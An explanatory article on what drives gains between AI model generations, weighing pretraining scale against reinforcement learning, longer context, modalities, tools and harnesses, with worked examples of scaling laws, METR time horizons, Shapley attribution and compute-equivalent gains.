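# Do AI models improve through scaling alone, or through new modalities, longer context and tools?

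## What changes between one model generation and the next

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other general-purpose AI products run on these models. Developers release a new generation every few months, and each usually solves harder problems than the last and works for longer without help. Researchers disagree about why. Part of the improvement comes from *scaling*, or training bigger networks on more data with more computation. But developers also change the training method, train models on images and sound, let them work longer on each answer, let them take in more text at once, and connect them to search engines and other software.

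These changes rarely come one at a time. OpenAI's 2026 release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI updated Codex, its agent software, at the same time, and reported that the new model and software together finished web tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous setup with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from each. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better coding, reasoning and vision in a single release, along with faster output and a lower price.

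### The parts of a system, in the order developers make them

*Pretraining* comes first and usually takes longest. The developer shows the network enormous quantities of text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. The usual measure of success is the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

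loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the summed loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, so a lower loss is better. The loss measures how well the model predicts tokens, not how many tasks it completes.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers first, then use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever scored well. RL is easiest when a program can score the attempts, for example by checking the answer to a sum or running tests on code. *Reasoning models* are models that RL has trained to write out long working before they answer.

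Training also largely determines a model's context window and modalities. The *context window* is the maximum number of input tokens the model can handle at once. *Modalities* are the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images, sound or video.

Everything else happens when somebody uses the model. *Inference compute* is the computation used to produce an answer, and it grows roughly with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. *Tools* are outside programs, such as a calculator or a web browser, which the model calls by writing a request in a set format. *Retrieval* fetches passages from a database or the web and adds them to the model's context. The *harness*, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that carries out the model's requests and runs it as an agent.

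*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model and its harness, and divides the harness into six parts. An observation interface determines what the model sees of its surroundings. A context manager selects what goes into the context window, a control loop determines when to call the model again, and an action interface carries out the model's commands. The other two parts are a store for files and progress, and a layer that checks results and enforces permissions.

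From here on, *model* means the trained network alone, and *system* means the model together with its harness, tools and data sources. The *product* adds screens, prices and safeguards to the system. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are one model sold as two products. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in those fields must apply for Mythos.

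### One request, followed through a system

Suppose a user uploads a 200-page contract and asks a model to check it against current law. At 500 words a page, the contract is 100,000 words long, or roughly 130,000 tokens. If the context window is large enough, the harness can give the model the whole contract at once. If not, the harness has to supply it in pieces and keep notes, and a definition on page 4 that changes the meaning of a clause on page 180 may get lost. If some of the annexes are scans, either the model needs to handle images or the harness needs a separate program to turn them into text.

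The model's knowledge of English and legal drafting, including what an indemnity is and how courts tend to read one, comes mostly from pretraining. RL has made it more likely to work through a contract's clauses in order, check its conclusions and call a tool when it lacks a fact. Inference compute determines how much reasoning it can write about each clause.

A model's training data stop at some date, so they don't include an amendment that parliament passed last month. To find current law, the model writes a search query, the harness (the software around the model) runs it, and the text of the amended statute enters the context. The harness also keeps a list of the clauses already done and repeats a search that failed. It may also check that every statute in the draft report exists. The product then shows the user a report with links.

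Without search, a model reviewing a contract relies on the law as it stood when its training data were collected, however large the model is. A very weak model with perfect search would have the right statute in its context but misapply it. How much the model and search each contribute depends on the contract. Search would add very little in a field where the law has not changed for years, and a test built from such contracts would make it look nearly useless.

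### Two meanings of "scaling alone"

In the narrow sense, scaling alone means using more parameters, data and computation in pretraining without changing the method. In the broad sense, it means using more computation at any stage, including during RL and when the model answers. Using ten times as much computation for RL therefore counts as scaling only in the broad sense, and as an addition to scaling in the narrow sense.

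| Change | Scaling in the narrow sense? | Scaling in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run, same method | Yes | Yes |
| More RL | No | Yes |
| Longer working before each answer | No | Yes |
| Longer context window | No | Partly: more computation per answer, but usually new methods too |
| Better training method or choice of data | No | No |
| New modality, search tool or harness | No | No |

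Many disputes about scaling depend on whether the speaker means it broadly, including RL compute, or means only pretraining. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, discusses two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, and cites OpenAI's report that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1. Greenblatt guessed that most of the improvement came from RL, since the pretrained model o3 was built on was probably not much better than the one under o1. People who use the broad meaning can therefore cite o3 as a clear success for scaling, while people who use the narrow one can cite it as a case where pretraining contributed little, even if they agree on all the facts.

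Better methods fall outside both senses, and Greenblatt gives them more weight than computation in the Redwood essay. He estimated that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year from then on, and that better methods were equivalent to roughly another 4.5-fold increase a year. Together, these amount to about 16-fold annual growth in "effective" compute, though he described the estimate as eyeballing. He thought that a system trained with only GPT-4's compute but 2025 methods would not be much worse than o3.

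Computation and method are hard to separate. RL needs *environments*, which are tasks with some way of scoring them. Greenblatt would count the cost of generating these in bulk with an AI system as more training compute. He would class environments that a company pays people to build by hand as data, which the company can keep buying, as it does chips.

### Three positions on where ability comes from

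One view is that scale supplies a model's ability and other advances only bring it out. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. His claim is broader than scaling alone because it covers all of pretraining, including improved methods. Raschka gives a compatible account, in which pretraining provides the model's knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

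Others think the additions are themselves a large source of ability. Greenblatt of Redwood Research partly agrees. In a May 2025 essay, he judged that RL was yielding more improvement than further pretraining, and he listed RL and longer context among the changes that can improve performance on real tasks without lowering the loss. But he thought harnesses had so far added very little to general autonomous software engineering. Guo and colleagues see harnesses differently, citing SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose designers substantially raised scores on a software-repair benchmark by changing the interface between model and computer without changing the model.

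Guo and colleagues hold that an agent's quality emerges from the interaction of model, harness and task, not from the harness alone, which makes them the clearest proponents of the view that the components multiply each other. They add that developers increasingly train models to do the planning, tool use and error recovery that harnesses used to provide, so a gain that appears to come from software in one generation can appear to come from the model in the next.

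These views lead to different predictions. If everything besides pretraining only brings out abilities the model already gained from it, gains from RL should stop once those abilities are fully brought out, a possibility that Greenblatt left open. If the additions are a separate source of ability, a smaller model with them should outperform a larger one without them, on tasks the larger one cannot do with any prompt. If the components multiply each other's effects, the same tool should help a strong model more than a weak one, at least until the test has too few hard questions left to show the difference.

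### Two yardsticks

Comparing model generations requires a measure that stays useful across them. A single benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models once they score close to 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing better on the harder ones. An ECI value means little by itself, so Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score for a model at any point on the index.

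Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported an early ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, which the overall scores don't show. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

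The other yardstick is the *time horizon* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

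where t is the human working time and a and b are fitted for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the curve crosses one half, that is, e^(a/b). For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This does not mean that GPT-5 could work unattended for that long. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and even near the horizon the results are uneven: on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

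Two features of METR's method matter for explaining why models improve. METR runs every model inside a harness with tools, and chooses the harness after trials on a small set of tasks, so the time horizon measures the model and harness together. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Estimates become very imprecise at the top end. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval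 from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its task set could not measure reliably above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra now manages tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

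### Why the driver matters to a forecaster

A trend line is enough for forecasting as long as the factors behind it keep growing at their past rates. But these factors grow at different rates and have different limits. Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to slow by perhaps 2029, as investment or chip-making capacity ran short, while the supply of good environments limited RL at the time.

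*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast that followed METR's revision of its estimates for 2026, put growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when Faisal reports a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. Reasoning from RL had also led to overestimates of progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case that a large increase in RL would bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. RL did increase, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024.

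Whether RL or pretraining drives the gains also affects which abilities improve. RL has improved coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. A forecaster who credits RL with most of the recent gains would expect this gap between checkable tasks and other work to last. There is more reason to expect gains in work that nobody can grade automatically if pretraining is responsible, and a forecaster who holds that view would watch OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026)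 found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

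## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to forecast the result of a larger one. The best-known law for language models predicts the pretraining loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

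L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. It isn't zero, because several words could reasonably follow "I really like". A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size, and B/D^b the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by only 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 18%.

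### A worked example

To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. If a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the result with the published constants and with a later correction.

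| | Published fit: Chinchilla | Published fit: 10× compute | Corrected fit: Chinchilla | Corrected fit: 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after recovering 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitting the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions, and that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best constants. The original constants imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann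 and colleagues' other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this ratio holds even with a 15% uncertainty in the models' parameter counts.

A drop from 1.94 to 1.86 looks like a poor return on ten times the compute, and the next tenfold increase would bring only another 0.05. But the loss is a logarithm. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and over a passage of 100 tokens the small gains multiply, making the correct passage about 1,300 times more probable. Chinchilla itself shows that a small difference in loss can matter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used the same compute on four times as many parameters and far fewer tokens, and the published formula puts its loss about 0.06 higher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions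 in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. (Chinchilla also had a slightly different optimiser and tokenizer.)

However, the drop in average loss doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better. A drop of 0.07 could be 0.07 on every token, or 7 on one token in a hundred and nothing on the rest. If that one token is the answer to a sum, the model in the second case is far more useful.

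The formula also holds only for the training method and data used to fit it. It assumes that the model sees each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, but developers often repeat data. A better training method changes the constants, and some methods help more as models grow. Finding a law can also depend on trying enough combinations of training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. They found no law when they tried only 4 combinations at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

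### From loss to ability

Whether a model answers a particular question depends on its loss on the tokens of that answer, which may be much higher or lower than its average loss, L. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, add that if nothing like the question occurs in the training text, the loss on its answer may also depend on other things, such as the model's size. No formula for L therefore gives a score on a law exam or a coding test, and researchers have to measure how L relates to scores on each task.

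Du and colleagues did so for 12 tasks in English and Chinese. They pretrained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data with the same architecture. Models with equal loss got equal scores, whether they reached that loss through size or longer training. On most of the tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, scores stayed at 25%, the result of guessing among four options, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. (This threshold can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, since losses depend on the test text and the tokenizer.) *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used the term "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which nobody can therefore predict by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

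Some scores are easier to forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting loss first. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, its forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

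The evidence against a general link is also substantial. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On one task, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than those trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on program code. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models can do better on tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, especially once that loss is close to its minimum.

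Much of this conflict comes from the pretraining data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of pretraining data determines how loss relates to performance on tasks, while model size, training settings and even large changes of architecture matter little. So two models trained on the same data to the same loss should have about the same abilities. But this doesn't allow anyone to forecast what a model with a lower loss than any so far will be able to do. Developers also change their data from one generation to the next, so an outsider who sees only the falling loss can be confident that the models have become better at prediction, but can't tell which tasks they have improved at.

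### What pretraining cannot supply

Even a model whose loss had reached the floor, E, would only be the best possible predictor given the text in its context, and for many questions that text doesn't determine the answer. If somebody chose a four-digit code at random this morning, the best prediction gives each of the 10,000 possibilities the same probability, and more parameters or training text cannot improve on it. The same limit applies to last month's amendment in the contract example and to a company's private sales figures. Retrieval addresses this by adding the missing text to the context.

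Inputs that a model cannot process are a similar case. A text-only model cannot process the scanned annex itself, and a written description includes only what its writer thought worth mentioning.

For facts that occur in the training text, retrieval and scale can partly replace each other. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla, which answered without looking anything up, with the best retrieval system of the time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, Chinchilla scored 35.5% and the retrieval system 54.4%. On TriviaQA the gap was smaller, 64.6% against 72.5%. The two systems used different models, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of retrieval. The results also date from 2022, and later models have been trained on much more text.

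Exact calculation is different because the question already contains all the information needed for the answer, but the model may not do enough computation to reach it. A *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, however hard the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits what it can do in one step. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts, if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, it can solve only problems expressible in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, a language for statements such as "most positions in the input hold a 1". In practice, these are problems that split into many small parts that a machine can work on at the same time.

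If five cups in a row are rearranged according to a long list of instructions, finding where each cup ends up seems to require following the instructions in order. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that this problem lies outside the class. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one step for lists of every length. Adding parameters would then help with longer lists only if some of the new parameters went into extra layers.

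Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit, because each written token becomes input for the next. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write before answering. A number of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough for the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

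These proofs give a theoretical reason why reasoning models can do things that a larger model answering at once cannot. But they concern what *some* setting of the parameters could compute, and training may never find that setting. Multiplying two long numbers is within the narrow class, so the proofs don't explain why a model gets a product wrong in one step. Given enough steps, a transformer could in principle do whatever a calculator does, only more slowly and with more chances for error. A calculator therefore reduces computation and errors, whereas a search tool can supply information that the model couldn't work out in any number of steps.

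### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The formula for pretraining loss also leaves out RL, which trains models to use such written steps well. How much RL matters depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models straight out of pretraining with the best post-trained models built with the same pretraining compute. The pretrained models were close to the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, but far behind them in hard mathematics and in following instructions. The best mathematics scores at a given level of pretraining compute also kept rising over time, so something other than pretraining compute was improving them.

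Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law of RL in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They measured the share of held-out problems that the model solved, R, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R₀ is the score before RL, and C is the compute spent on RL. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, k sets how steep the curve is, and R_max is the maximum score. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

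The ceiling holds only for one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Many of the adjustments that researchers debate changed only how fast the model approached it, but some changed the ceiling itself. For example, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. So even if RL counts as scaling, its gains don't all come from compute.

It is also hard to predict when performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the range used for fitting, the two were often almost indistinguishable. At nearly twice that compute, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler law, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics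 but weaker for coding and planning. That extension was small compared with the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3.

Returns to RL also depend on the pretraining before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, where all the data could be controlled. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of written-out analysis, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. For a given amount of RL, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final score well. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. More pretraining also led to higher scores and faster gains in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on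 mathematical text. This is good evidence that pretraining and RL multiply each other's effects, although all these models are much smaller than commercial ones.

It is less settled whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it has. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that RL mostly concentrates on a few existing approaches. However, 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier answers to that question had used. These strategies may not be new to the model, because 16 samples can miss a strategy that it uses once in a thousand attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model usually solved more of the math problems than the RL-trained model did. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the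 original model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found a similar split in chess. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened moves that the model already preferred, and on hard ones it sometimes made the model more likely to play correct moves that had been almost absent before.

For a user who asks only once, a model that goes from succeeding once in a thousand tries to succeeding reliably has effectively gained a new ability. Whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable matters more to a forecaster, because it bears on whether the gains from RL will run out.

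### The bitter lesson

Many researchers who expect more progress from scale than from additions such as new modalities or tools appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton wrote that, over 70 years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use growing amounts of computation then overtook those programs by a wide margin. He named learning and search as two such methods.

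One reading of the essay is that harnesses, tools and other additions are the new hand-built knowledge, and that bigger models will make them unnecessary. This has happened to some of them, such as the planning and error recovery that Guo and colleagues mention. Earlier chess models often relied on a separate search program to look ahead, whereas Shen and colleagues trained theirs to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They were not trying to build the strongest player, so their work shows that a model can learn to search, but not that it searches better than a separate program. Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern among RL recipes, where some that looked best with little compute fell behind with more.

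But Sutton counted search among the methods that won out. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, without the human games that its predecessor had learned from, but kept the search. Letting a language model make many attempts and keeping one that passes a check is a simple form of search, and it may also remain useful as models improve. Results from Krajewski and colleagues on a set of programming problems suggest that it doesn't only help weak models. They measured the shortfall as the negative logarithm of the pass rate, and each doubling of the number of attempts removed a larger proportion of it in models with more training compute. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes, so the benefit depends on having a reliable way to check answers.

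The lesson doesn't especially favour pretraining either. A 2025 essay by David Silver and Sutton argues for an "era of experience" in which systems learn by acting and seeing the results. Shen and colleagues cite the essay and contrast this approach with putting ever more compute into imitating human text.

The history therefore supports the forecast that models will outgrow only the additions that contain somebody's idea of how to do the work. For example, a better model may well not need a harness rule that makes it go through a contract clause by clause. But a larger model will need a search tool that fetches last month's amendment just as much, because the tool supplies information rather than a method.

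## How an improvement can be divided among its causes

To separate the effect of a new model from that of new tools released with it, evaluators need four test runs, with the old and new models each tested with and without the tools. Medical researchers use the same arrangement, a *2 × 2 factorial design*, to test two treatments in one trial. Some patients get both treatments, some get neither, and the rest get only one.

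Suppose the four runs give these success rates on the same tasks (the figures are invented):

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| New model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Gain from new model | 20 points | 40 points | |

The total gain, from the old model without tools to the new model with them, is 50 points. If we add the new model first, the score rises from 20% to 40%, and adding the tools then raises it to 70%, so the model adds 20 points and the tools add 30. If we add the tools first, they add only 10 points and the model adds 40. Neither order is more correct, so a company promoting its model could use these four runs to attribute 40 of the 50 points to the model, and a company selling agent software could use them to attribute 30 to the tools.

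The two counts disagree because part of the gain appears only when the new model and the tools are combined. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the standard formula for this *interaction*:

interaction = both − new model only − tools only + neither = 70 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 20 points

The new model alone adds 20 points, the tools alone add 10, and the remaining 20 need both. The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work, averages each change's contribution over the two orders in which the changes can be made. It gives the model (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and the tools (30 + 10)/2 = 20, so each gets half of the 20 points that need both.

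That equal split is only a convention, and the four separate results are often more useful to a forecaster. Adding the tools would raise the old model's score by 10 points and the new model's by 30, so the average of 20 would not be observed in either case.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because the errors of all four runs add up. Walter and Belo warn that factorial trials often have too few patients to detect them. If each run in the example used a different set of 100 tasks, the 20-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

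### More than two components

With more components, the Shapley value averages each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. *AgentSHAP* (2025) notes that an exact calculation needs a result for every combination. There are 32 combinations for five components and 1,024 for ten.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts of agent software: a search tool, and prompts for planning, keeping notes, structured reasoning and checking each step. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the test was 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct one. The Shapley value was +17.7 points for the search tool and −2.9 points for planning.

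These averages combine very different results. The structured-reasoning prompt lowered the score by about 7 points when Liu added it to the search tool alone, but raised it by about 9 when the planning and checking prompts were also present. Adding the checking prompt to the search tool lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about 7 points and raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by about 7. Differences of that size could be due to chance in single runs of 100 questions, but the search tool's contribution is far too large to be explained that way.

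*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses Shapley values to explain progress over longer periods. It attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in text prediction to greater scale and the rest to better pretraining methods, depending on which two models it compares.

### Converting gains into training compute

A gain of 10 points on a maths test is hard to compare with 10 points on a coding test. The *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG) puts both in the same unit by giving the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. For the tools in the example, the calculation has four steps:

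1. Measure the old model without tools: 20%.
2. Measure it with tools: 30%.
3. Use the scaling curve to find how much training compute a model without tools would need to reach 30%. Suppose the new model differs from the old one only in having ten times the training compute, so that a tenfold increase brings 20 points. If each further tenfold increase brings another 20, then 10 points require √10, or about 3.2, times the compute.
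4. Report the factor: a CEG of 3.2.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that an improvement shifts the curve of ability against training compute sideways, because a model needs less compute to reach the same level. But the curves with and without an addition may not be parallel. The same tools add 30 points to the new model, equivalent to multiplying its compute by 10^1.5, or about 32. Calculating this multiple also requires extending the curve without tools to 70%, well above the score of any model without tools in the example.

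Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, were the first to apply the CEG systematically to improvements made after pretraining. They sorted these into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (harnesses), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for further training. They used published results rather than new experiments, looking for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the CEG.

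| Enhancement | Type | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; no gain in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one set of language tasks; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
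| Chain of thought: examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Prompting | About 9 on school maths | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Choosing solutions | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva: further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

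Toolformer had fewer than 7 billion parameters but beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times as much training compute. A summary by Epoch AI reports that some enhancements improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost.

That comparison leaves out the computation used to produce answers. Picking the best of 100 solutions takes little computation for somebody who wants to solve one hard problem, but a lot in a product with millions of users. Four of the six enhancements in the table increase the computation per answer, so part of their gain counts as scaling in the broad sense.

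Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

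Epoch AI attributed the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in roughly equal parts to reasoning training and to longer working before each answer. A tenfold gain, for example, would be about threefold from each, multiplied together. The calculation left out one of the four possible runs, the older model with longer working, so it counted the training first and attributed any interaction between the two to the longer working. It also relied on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially the older model with reasoning training added.

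### What the factor depends on

The CEG depends as much on the scaling curve as on the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues calculated a CEG of 9 for chain of thought from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. This made scaling look less effective, and chain of thought more effective by comparison. When they repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, they got CEGs between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless. Most of those tests also involved less mathematics, so the curve explains only part of the difference.

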